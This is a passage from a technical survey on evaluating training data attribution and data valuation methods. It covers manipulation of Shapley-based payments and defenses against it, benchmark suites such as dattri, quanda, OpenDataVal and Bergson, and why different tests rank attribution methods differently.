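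Including the altered images therefore changed the model. But label memorization is a form of self-influence, so it only shows that the model learned to label those images. Test accuracy did not fall significantly, and there is no evidence that it improved. A buyer who pays for memorization would be paying for a change to the model that has no clear benefit.

A third study, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026), examined federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. The lowest-ranked of ten participants added synthetic examples, mainly of classes that were rare or missing in its own data. Its rank by Shapley value rose from tenth to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and network. The rise probably reflects a mixture of real and inflated contributions.

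In one combination, the shared model's accuracy also rose by 7 points, so the participant may have earned its higher score. In another, accuracy fell by 4 points, which makes the higher score much harder to justify. Because Gao and colleagues chose the participant for being last, chance could only improve its rank. In one case, even sending random noise moved it up to seventh.

Retraining settles the question only if the evaluator controls the data used for retraining. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how participants can raise their Shapley values by misreporting their data during the retraining runs that determine those values. The evaluator therefore needs fixed copies of A, A′ and B, which are hard to get in federated learning because participants keep their data private.

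### Defenses

Burnat and Davidson's defense groups near-identical examples, keeps one representative of each group, and computes payments for groups instead of accounts. When a supplier duplicated its examples and spread the copies over several accounts, its ordinary Shapley payment rose by a factor of 1.74. With the defense, the payment was 0.96 times what it would have been without the duplication. The defense did nothing against a supplier who split distinct examples between accounts, where the factor stayed at 1.61. Preventing that requires evidence of who owns each account.

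The defense also depends on how similar two examples must be to count as the same. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 stopped the attack with near-duplicates on CIFAR-10, but news articles required a threshold of 0.90 or lower. If the threshold is too low, the method merges data from independent suppliers. In the simulated market, a threshold of 0.85 made the problem worse by raising the gain from splitting distinct examples from 1.60 to 1.84.

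Do and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests *differential privacy* as a protection. It guarantees that one training example can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ (plus a small allowance). Ignoring the allowance, an example's label memorization can then be at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$. This limit is about 0.10 at ε = 0.1, which would rule out most of the increase they measured, and 0.63 at ε = 1, which would have allowed nearly all of it. Strict guarantees usually make a model less accurate.

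*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the single score with an interval that provably contains an example's influence for every training distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. A wide interval would give an evaluator reason not to base a payment on the score. The paper reports that extending this method directly to deep networks fails badly, because changes along directions in which the data varies little affect the scores disproportionately.

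Filtering out suspicious contributions may not help much either. Gao and colleagues tried a standard defense that removes unusual model updates. It caught the dishonest participant in at most 2% of training rounds, while picking one of the ten participants at random would have caught it in 10%.

### What a robustness metric should report

No single number can describe how well a method resists manipulation, because the result depends on the attack. These studies suggest that a useful metric should state four things:

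1. *The threat.* Who is cheating, what do they know, and what do they want? When Gao and colleagues adapted the shadow and outlier attacks to federated learning, the lowest-ranked participant reached only sixth and eighth place, compared with fourth for their own attack. A method that resists one attack may therefore fail against another.
2. *The permitted change.* How much may the attacker alter, and how much accuracy may the model lose? The changes in Wang and colleagues' images are barely visible, whereas a person would easily notice the transformed images in Do and colleagues' study.
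3. *The gain in score.* Shares before and after the attack are more informative than a ratio alone, and random changes of the same size should serve as a control. Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, DataMarket-Gym, reports the ratio as "manipulation gain" for several attacks, including duplication and splitting.
4. *The gain in true effect.* This requires retraining with the honest data, with the altered data and with neither. If the honest effect is close to zero, the difference between the two effects is more stable than their ratio.

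The fourth item requires the most compute. Suppose a supplier's honest data raises test accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With R runs per dataset, the estimated effect has a standard error of $0.3\sqrt{2/R}$ points. Reducing this to 0.03 points takes 200 runs for each of the three datasets, or 600 in total, compared with 500 for an LDS under the original protocol.

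## Shared libraries and benchmark suites

Testing an attribution method can require training hundreds of models. Shared suites publish these models so that other groups don't have to repeat the work, and most also provide common code for methods and metrics. Without these suites, researchers test different models, train on different fractions of the data, use anywhere from 1 to 100 seeds per subset, and often write their own implementations of competing methods. As Bareeva and colleagues point out, results from separate studies are therefore often not directly comparable.

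Reported LDS values for EK-FAC on GPT-2 differ widely, but they can agree closely when the setup is the same. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary and colleagues measured 0.464, close to the 0.468 reported earlier for the same setup.

### dattri

*dattri*, a library by Deng, Li and colleagues, launched in 2024 with four families of methods: influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and *representer point selection*, which uses a network's last layer to split a prediction into contributions from individual training examples. Its metrics are noisy-label detection, leave-one-out correlation and the LDS. The six benchmark settings are logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class version of it, a model that generates piano music, and a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. dattri supplies trained models and ground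 truth, so testing a new method only requires computing its attribution scores.

Influence functions did well on logistic regression, as expected, since it meets the assumptions of the influence formula. TRAK did best in most of the neural-network settings. The choice of test model can therefore decide which method a paper recommends.

### quanda

Bareeva and colleagues offer a wider range of metrics in their toolkit, quanda. Its documentation lists eleven:

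- the LDS;
- three measures for fact tracing, namely Recall@k, the mean reciprocal rank and the tail-patch score;
- the detection of classes, subclasses, wrong labels and shortcuts;
- top-k cardinality and model randomization;
- a test with mixed datasets, modeled on Hammoudeh and Lowd's handwritten zeros labeled "airplane".

Many tests of attribution methods require a model trained on altered data. To save users that step, quanda includes 33 ready-made benchmarks, each combining a metric, a dataset and a trained model. They cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, a collection of animal photographs, BERT on a question-answering task, and fact tracing with GPT-2. An early release by Bareeva and colleagues had seven, all on MNIST.

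The LDS benchmark takes the most compute to build. For each of four datasets, quanda stores 100 models trained on random subsets. quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page recommends running these models on the queries once and saving the outputs. The outputs don't depend on the attribution method, so evaluating another method only requires computing its attribution scores.

However, quanda stores only one model per subset, which is too few to correct for training noise. Users can still compare methods on the same 100 models, but these scores aren't comparable with five-seed scores from papers.

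The quanda paper demonstrates the toolkit on ResNet-18 models fine-tuned on two altered versions of Tiny ImageNet. In one version, 30% of the labels were wrong. In the other, Bareeva and colleagues merged all cats into one class and all dogs into another, drew yellow boxes on pomegranates, and added 200 sketches of pandas labeled "basketball". They compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and random scores. Since they used simplified versions of TRAK, influence functions and TracIn, the results demonstrate the software better than they rank the methods.

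### OpenDataVal and the value of data

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, built a suite for *data valuation*, which gives each training example one number for its contribution to the model's overall performance. An attribution score concerns a single query. To see the difference, let $c_q(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the dataset S gets validation example q right, and 0 otherwise. With Q validation examples, the simplest value of training example $z_m$ is the change in accuracy when it is left out:

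$$v_m=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big[c_q(\mathcal D)-c_q(\mathcal D\setminus\{z_m\})\big].$$

Opposite effects cancel in this sum, and rare effects add little to it. If a blurry picture of a cat helps the model recognize five more cats but also makes it mistake five dogs for cats, the picture's value is zero, although it explains ten predictions. If one page is the only source for the moon's diameter and matters for only one of 10,000 validation questions, the page's value is 0.0001, even though it fully accounts for that answer. A company buying data may reasonably care about the overall value, but someone investigating one answer needs scores for that query.

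OpenDataVal contains eleven valuation algorithms and nine datasets (six tabular, two text and one image). Its four tasks are finding wrong labels, finding examples with noise added to their features, removing the most valuable examples first, and adding the least valuable first. In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples and repeated each experiment 50 times.

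OpenDataVal found that no algorithm did best on every task. Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding wrong labels. On a particle-physics dataset with 20% wrong labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the runner-up and 0.29 for random values. But accuracy often fell less after removing the examples that Data-OOB valued most than after removing random ones. Data-OOB trains many models on random samples and checks whether the models that never saw an example predict its label. If they do, the label is probably correct, but the example may also be redundant, which would explain why removing it does little harm.

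By contrast, AME, the method Lin and colleagues used to find poisoned examples, was among the best in the removal task but only about as good as random values at finding wrong labels. LAVA, which doesn't train a model, was usually the best algorithm for noisy features.

Another algorithm, listed as "InfluenceFunction", did about as well as random values on both detection tasks. It appears to be an estimate from random subsets rather than Koh and Liang's formula, since Jiang and colleagues trained 1,000 models for it and cite a study of memorization as its source. Its result therefore isn't good evidence against the influence functions discussed so far.

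Metrics with similar names can differ too. All three suites test the detection of wrong labels, but OpenDataVal splits the values into two clusters and computes an F1 score, dattri computes the AUC, and quanda measures the area under a curve that shows what share of the wrong labels a user has found after inspecting a given share of the data. If a share p of the labels is wrong, quanda's area is

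$$A=\frac p2+(1-p)\,\mathrm{AUC}.$$

With 30% wrong labels, a ranking with an AUC of 0.80 gets 0.71 from quanda, and even a perfect ranking gets only 0.85.

### Bergson

*Bergson*, a library for language models by Quirke and colleagues, includes the first open-source implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. One command computes the LDS by retraining the model on hundreds of subsets of the training data. For models too large to retrain, Bergson provides a set of synthetic facts and measures whether a method retrieves the texts that imply them.

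To check their code, Quirke and colleagues repeated Ilyas and Engstrom's fine-tuning of GPT-2. They had to choose a batch size because the original paper didn't specify one, and they set their own value for an optimizer setting that the results are sensitive to. Their independent implementation also gave MAGIC a near-perfect LDS, 0.98 across 400 retrained models, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

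The other gaps are harder to interpret, partly because Ilyas and Engstrom's single-run design favors MAGIC and partly because TrackStar used compressed gradients here, while EK-FAC used full ones.

Bergson can also score individual tokens, and Quirke and colleagues used this for a removal test on a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. This is good evidence that the scores identify influential tokens, although the test covered only one behavior and only fine-tuning data.

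On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson ran full attribution on models of up to 72 billion parameters with Grad-Dot and 14 billion with EK-FAC. dattri reached 1.5 billion with Grad-Dot and 0.77 billion with EK-FAC, and its EK-FAC code needed a patch to run on language models. That a library can compute scores for a model of a given size doesn't mean anyone has checked the scores at that size. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model is more than 100 times larger than the GPT-2 model on which EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.26.

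### Published retraining banks

Bergson doesn't supply retrained models, but Vary and colleagues have published *retraining banks*, which contain the outputs of the 28,000 models they trained for their noise corrections. Each model was trained on half of the training data. The banks cover 2,000 queries for ResNet-9, 2,000 for BERT and 481 for GPT-2. To test a new method, a researcher computes scores for these queries on a model trained in the same way, adds up the scores of the examples in each subset, and correlates the sums with the stored outputs.

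At the speeds Park and colleagues reported, one GPU would need about 4 days to reproduce the ResNet-9 runs and 48 days for the BERT runs. Unlike quanda's stored models, the banks also have enough seeds per subset to correct for training noise.

However, the banks record only the log-odds of the correct answer for the two classifiers and the negative loss for GPT-2. A researcher who wants to study another output, or the effect of removing 1% of the data, has to train new models.

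Public test results also make it easy to try dozens of settings and report only the best result. The usual precaution is to choose the settings on some of the queries and subsets and report the LDS on the others.

### The suites side by side

The last code change to dattri was on November 27, 2025, according to Good First Issue's *TRAIS-Lab/dattri* listing, and the benchmark files date from November 18, according to Hugging Face's *TRAIS Lab* page. The listing appears to be from December 2025, so it would not include any later changes. In the table, "largest model" means the largest in a suite's benchmarks or LDS test, not the largest its code can handle.

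| Suite | Data | Largest model | Metrics | Retrained models supplied | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri | Images, music, text | GPT-2 | Wrong labels, leave-one-out correlation, LDS | Yes | Code changed November 2025 or later |
| quanda | Images, text | GPT-2 (BERT for the LDS) | LDS and ten others | 100 for each of four datasets | Under active development |
| OpenDataVal | Tables, text, images | Logistic regression, partly on features from larger networks | Wrong labels, noisy features, removal, addition | No | Regular updates promised in 2023 |
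| Bergson | Text | GPT-2 | LDS, Recall@k, mean reciprocal rank | No, retrains on request | In use by 2025, paper published in 2026 |
| Retraining banks | Images, text | GPT-2 | LDS | Outputs of 28,000 runs | Released in 2026 |

### What the suites leave out

None of these suites supplies retrained models larger than GPT-2. *DATE-LM* tests practical tasks on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and CATT tests invented facts on a 4-billion-parameter model, but neither provides models retrained on random subsets of the data. Researchers still have no shared ground truth for how large models would have behaved if they had been pretrained on different data.

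The suites also largely omit group effects. The LDS rarely tests the removal of every copy of a repeated fact, and none of the suites has a top-removal test for single queries among its main metrics. OpenDataVal removes groups of valuable examples, but it measures the effect on overall accuracy. One obstacle is that a top-removal test needs new models for each method's ranking, so nobody can train them in advance. A suite could instead plant groups of duplicates and store models trained with none, some or all of the copies, since every method could be tested on the same models.

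The suites also don't measure resistance to manipulation. Jiang and colleagues warn that data suppliers might duplicate or alter their data to earn more, and that most valuation algorithms aren't designed to handle this, but OpenDataVal has no task that tests for it. Burnat and Davidson's DataMarket-Gym does test several of these attacks, but it measures their effect on payments to suppliers, not on explanations of single outputs.

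## Why methods rank differently under different tests

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about the same two methods from one benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, which labels encyclopedia sentences with the facts they state. Park and colleagues used it to compare TRAK with BM25 and TracIn on mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model. For each fact the model had learned during fine-tuning, each method ranked a pool made up of the examples labeled with that fact and 300 others. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

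To check which examples the model had needed, they then chose 50 of the facts and fine-tuned the pretrained model again, leaving out either the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, BM25's top 500, or all the labeled examples. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34 percentage points without TRAK's choices, 10 without BM25's and 12 without the labeled examples. TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding the labeled examples, but removing its top-ranked examples reduced the model's accuracy more.

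Park and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is at fault, not TRAK. A model could infer facts from sentences that don't state them, and it could also learn from word patterns. For example, a sentence about a Bulgarian could teach it what words for nationalities look like, so that it correctly calls someone from Korea a Korean.

### A repeat with stricter controls

Yu and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on the same type of model, but made the removed sets equal in size. The original experiment removed 17,914 examples for TRAK, 18,146 for BM25 and 10,780 labeled examples, out of 1.56 million. The repeat removed 11,522 examples each time.

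Yu and colleagues also retrained the model with new seeds and nothing removed, and it answered only 86% of their 50 facts correctly. Park and colleagues had measured every drop from 100%. If the same 14-point shortfall affected the original experiment, it would account for the entire drop after removing BM25's choices or the labeled examples, and the drop after removing TRAK's choices would shrink to about 20 points.

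The repeat covers both the published scores and scores based on the negative log-odds, the loss that had improved recall on Yu and colleagues' invented facts. For TRAK, the second version leaves out the average of 1 − p as a factor. "Related facts" in the table are other facts of the same kind as one of the 50, for instance other people's birthplaces. Drops are in percentage points, with standard errors over the retraining seeds:

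| Examples removed | Share of labeled examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 ± 4 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 ± 2 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 ± 2 | 15 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 8% | 7 ± 3 | 3 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 17% | 22 ± 3 | 8 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2 |
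| All labeled examples | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1 |

BM25 found three times as many labeled examples as TRAK with log-odds, but removing the examples BM25 chose lowered the model's performance by 15 points, compared with 40 for TRAK with log-odds. Removing every labeled example lowered it by only 9. The published version of TRAK did no better than BM25 in this experiment, possibly because Yu and colleagues computed its scores from a single model, while Park and colleagues used ten.

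The factor that hurt TRAK in this experiment had helped it on the LDS. When Park and colleagues removed the factor, TRAK's LDS on the two-class version of CIFAR-10 fell from 0.499 to 0.391. The two experiments also used different models and data, so the choice of test may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a design chosen for its high LDS may be poor at finding examples to remove.

Removing the highest-ranked examples also lowered scores on related facts outside the 50. According to Yu and colleagues, these examples included some from which a model learns what answers to a certain kind of question usually look like. For every point lost on related facts, removing the examples chosen by log-odds TRAK lowered the score on the 50 facts by about 3 points, and removing those chosen by BM25 lowered it by about 6. Someone who wants a model to forget one fact and keep the rest might prefer BM25,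 despite its smaller total effect.

### Different definitions of influence

An accurate method can do badly on a test that measures something other than what the method estimates. Li and colleagues put the three parts of an influence specification (the behavior, the change and the training process) into one formula. If B is the behavior, θ are the parameters of the original model and $\theta_k$ those after the change to example k and the training that follows, the influence on query q is

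$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big].$$

To find out how much these choices matter when estimation errors play no part, they used logistic regression on FashionMNIST. Training then has a single best solution, which a computer can find almost exactly. They trained on 20,000 pictures and ranked 1,000 candidates by their effect on each of 1,000 queries, varying one choice at a time. The last column gives the overlap between the top 5% of the two rankings, which would be 0.05 by chance:

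| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Top 5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behavior | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Behavior | Loss and correct logit | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Change | Removal and an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Change | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Process | One training step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.91 |
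| Process | One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 | 0.38 |

For a single training run, the loss and the soft margin give the same ranking because one always rises when the other falls, and Li and colleagues adjusted the signs to match. The rankings can differ when the values are averaged over several seeds. The hard margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. The correct logit alone leaves out the competing classes. If a training picture raises the logit for "shirt" by 1 and the logit for "coat" by 2, the model may become less confident that a shirt is a shirt, although the correct logit has gone up.

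The near-zero correlation in the last row arises because the inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples constrain the model, while one training step does not. Suppose that example A has a dot product of 10 with the query's gradient, in a direction with curvature 100, and example B has a dot product of 1, in a direction with curvature 0.1. One step ranks A first, by 10 to 1. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 for A and 10 for B, so B comes first after retraining. Both rankings are right. (Li and colleagues used some damping in this comparison, which makes the difference smaller than it would otherwise be.)

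A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, except that the rankings by removal and by extra weight were almost unrelated, with tau between −0.05 and 0.06. Exact solutions are much harder to find for such a network, so numerical error may explain part of this.

The choice of which model behavior to attribute can change which method scores higher. Li and colleagues compared TracIn with LiSSA, a way of computing influence functions, in a search for mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. LiSSA had the higher AUPRC when the methods attributed the loss, the usual default (0.54 to 0.35), but TracIn had the higher AUPRC when they attributed the correct logit (0.60 to 0.42). Both comparisons used the same network, wrong labels and metric.

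Another reversal occurred with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 clean science questions plus 500 with a wrong answer and 500 with an explanation copied from a different question. Methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when they attributed the answer's logit or margin, but only 0.11 to 0.13, about chance, when they attributed the loss on the explanation. For the copied explanations, gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.60 with the explanation's loss and 0.24 with the answer's margin.

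The labels in FTRACE-TREx record only what a sentence states, so they specify no behavior, change or training process. In the removal experiment, the behavior is a correct answer, the change is the removal of thousands of examples at once, and the process is fine-tuning from the pretrained model. TRAK's scores estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining, so they are much closer to the removal experiment than to the labels.

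*Concept-TRAK* checks whether the top-ranked pictures contain the concept in question, such as eyeglasses, instead of using the LDS. A program that only recognizes eyeglasses would pass this test without any information about the image generator.

### Different parts of the ranking

Tests can also disagree even when they share a definition of influence, because some use every score and others use only the highest. Suppose a model's output is the sum of its training examples' effects. One example has an effect of 3, a hundred have an effect of 1 each, and thousands have none. Method A finds the example with effect 3 and scores all the others zero. Method B scores the hundred smaller effects correctly but misses the large one.

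In a test like the LDS, let each random subset include every example with probability one half. An example with effect e then adds $e^2/4$ to the variance of the output, so the total is $(9+100)/4$. Pearson's correlation between the predicted and true outputs is

$$\rho_A=\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{109}}\approx 0.29,\qquad \rho_B=\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{109}}\approx 0.96.$$

B wins by a wide margin. But removing the top-ranked example changes the output by 3 for A and by only 1 for B, so A wins a top-removal test with k = 1. The result of that test also depends on k, because A's picks after the first are random and almost always have no effect. The two methods tie at k = 3, and B leads by 10 to 3 at k = 10.

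The exact rankings from Li and colleagues also show a difference between overall agreement and agreement at the top. The rankings for removal and for an extra weight of 0.1 were much more similar overall than those for the loss and the correct logit (tau of 0.77 compared with 0.41), but they shared fewer of their top examples (59% compared with 79%). Which pair counts as more alike can therefore depend on whether someone needs the complete ranking or only the top results.

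Two methods with similar LDS can still give different scores to the same training examples. TRAK can predict retrained CIFAR-10 models about as well as datamodels do, but Park and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.26 between the two methods' scores, counting only images with a nonzero datamodel weight. Errors in the scores could explain this low correlation even if both methods are estimating the same effects. If two lists of scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

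In practice, methods that do well on the whole ranking often do well at the top too, as most methods did in *LoRIF*. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) compared K-FAC influence functions with TRAK and with D-TRAK, Zheng and colleagues' modified version. K-FAC had the highest LDS, and retraining without 2% or 10% of the data showed that it also picked the more influential examples. A reversal like the one between A and B requires a method that does well on one part of the ranking and badly on another, which is most likely when the methods being compared work on very different principles.

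### When single scores lose information

The LDS adds up one score per example, even if the method has learned how examples work together. Heidari and colleagues give a case with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the data includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. A datamodel could learn this rule perfectly. But all four groups play equivalent roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and any two add up to 1/2. The sum is therefore the same for groups 1 and 3, which give an output of 1, as for groups 1 and 2, which give 0.

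They measured the size of this loss on real retraining results. One nonlinear datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outputs. When they replaced those predictions with sums of the datamodel's Shapley values, as their version of the LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.39. For a second type of nonlinear datamodel, it fell from 0.70 to 0.36. Linear datamodels score the same either way because their predictions are already sums, so the LDS can hide much of a nonlinear model's advantage over them. That advantage matters to users who want to predict the effect of removing a whole group of examples, but not to those who want one score per example.

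### How far methods agree with each other

Comparing methods directly shows which could replace one another, but not which are correct. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of five tasks, then scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

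Methods from different families agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores was negligible. Methods within the same family agreed more, but only moderately. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

The documents that each method ranked as most similar suggest some reasons for the differences. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to play a certain character. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the kind of response they called for. For instance, they grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, despite their unrelated topics.

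Schoenegger and Roth also used a pairwise test. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a small model on 80% of them. The model used the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. On the remaining pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.5, accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 0.65. Gradient similarity and influence functions did well on this test even though their rank correlation was negligible. They conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking, and that this may be why different families often do equally well on practical tasks.

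There is probably a less encouraging explanation. Kendall's tau is itself a count of pairs, so a method can't agree with another on most random pairs and still have a tau near zero for the same query. But the small model has only one input, so all it can do is keep the first method's order or reverse it, whichever fits better. Its accuracy for a query is therefore about

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

If tau is 0.6 for half of the queries and −0.6 for the other half, the average tau is zero and the average accuracy is 0.8. One method's scores then contain information about the other's, but using it requires knowing which queries need their order reversed. Anyone hoping to replace influence functions with gradient similarity would have to compute both on some documents for every query.

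Methods in the same family share errors as well as information, so high agreement among them isn't evidence that they are accurate. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models, so their results can't show which family comes closer to the true effects.

### Separating real disagreement from noise and tuning

Two tests can disagree by chance, so a repeat helps show whether the disagreement needs a deeper explanation. In the FTRACE-TREx repeat, the gap between BM25 and log-odds TRAK is 25 points with a standard error of about $\sqrt{4^2+5^2}\approx 6.4$, so it is very unlikely to come from variation between retraining seeds. The gap between BM25 and published TRAK is 7 points with a standard error of about 5.4, which is no evidence of a difference. These standard errors cover only variation between seeds. All runs used the same 50 facts, and another 50 could give somewhat different results.

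For any given query, noise in the retrained outputs doesn't favor one method over another, as Vary and colleagues show. Noise in the attribution scores, however, differs between methods and can reverse their order. Suppose that methods A and B would reach correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 without noise, and that the ratio of noise to signal in their scores is 4 for A and 0.5 for B. The measured correlations would then be:

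| Models averaged | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| No noise | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A paper would recommend B if it used one model and A if it used ten. Each recommendation would be right for its setting, but neither result would show what the two methods measure.

To find out whether low agreement between two methods reflects noise, a researcher can compute each method's scores twice, with separately trained models. Let $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ be the correlations of each method with its own second run, and $r_{AB}$ the correlation between the methods. If the errors in the different runs are independent, the correlation without noise is

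$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

If two methods have self-correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, a measured correlation of 0.33 between them corresponds to 0.95 without noise, which is almost complete agreement. A measured correlation of 0.05 corresponds to 0.14, so in that case the methods do rank the examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth trained one model for each combination of base model and task, so noise may account for some of the low agreement they found.

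Unequal tuning can be hard to detect because papers often don't report how they chose a competitor's settings. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark studies largely reuse the settings from the papers that introduced each method, although the best settings vary with the model and data. Reusing settings hurts some methods more than others. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, K-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small damping strength, while TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small. The paper reports results with both the best and the default damping, so readers can see how much of K-FAC's lead depends on tuning.

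The repeat on FTRACE-TREx is a less even comparison. Yu and colleagues chose EK-FAC's damping from a wide range of values, using 200 other facts, but gave TRAK a single, very small value. Wang and colleagues had found that TRAK does poorly with little damping when it keeps many gradient dimensions. EK-FAC's lead over published TRAK, 30 points to 8, may therefore be partly due to tuning. Tuning does not explain the rise from 8 to 40 between the two versions of TRAK, because both used the same damping.

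When two tests use the same attribution scores, a method's tuning and the noise in its scores can't explain why it wins one test and loses the other. The reversal must come from noise in the tests or from what they measure. Yu and colleagues' comparison used the same scores for both tests, because they counted the labeled examples in the same sets that they removed to measure the drop in accuracy. BM25 was far ahead of log-odds TRAK on the labels and clearly behind on the drop in accuracy, so the reversal is real. Reversals between separate studies are harder to interpret. BM25 had near-perfect recall on CATT and came second to last on the altered facts in *DATE-LM*, but the models, documents and settings all differed.

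When a reversal turns out to be real, the next step is to change one part of the specification at a time, as Li and colleagues did, until the rankings agree. If two methods estimate the same quantity and still disagree, at least one must be inaccurate. To find out which, a researcher needs a reference computed for that quantity, such as the outputs of retrained models.
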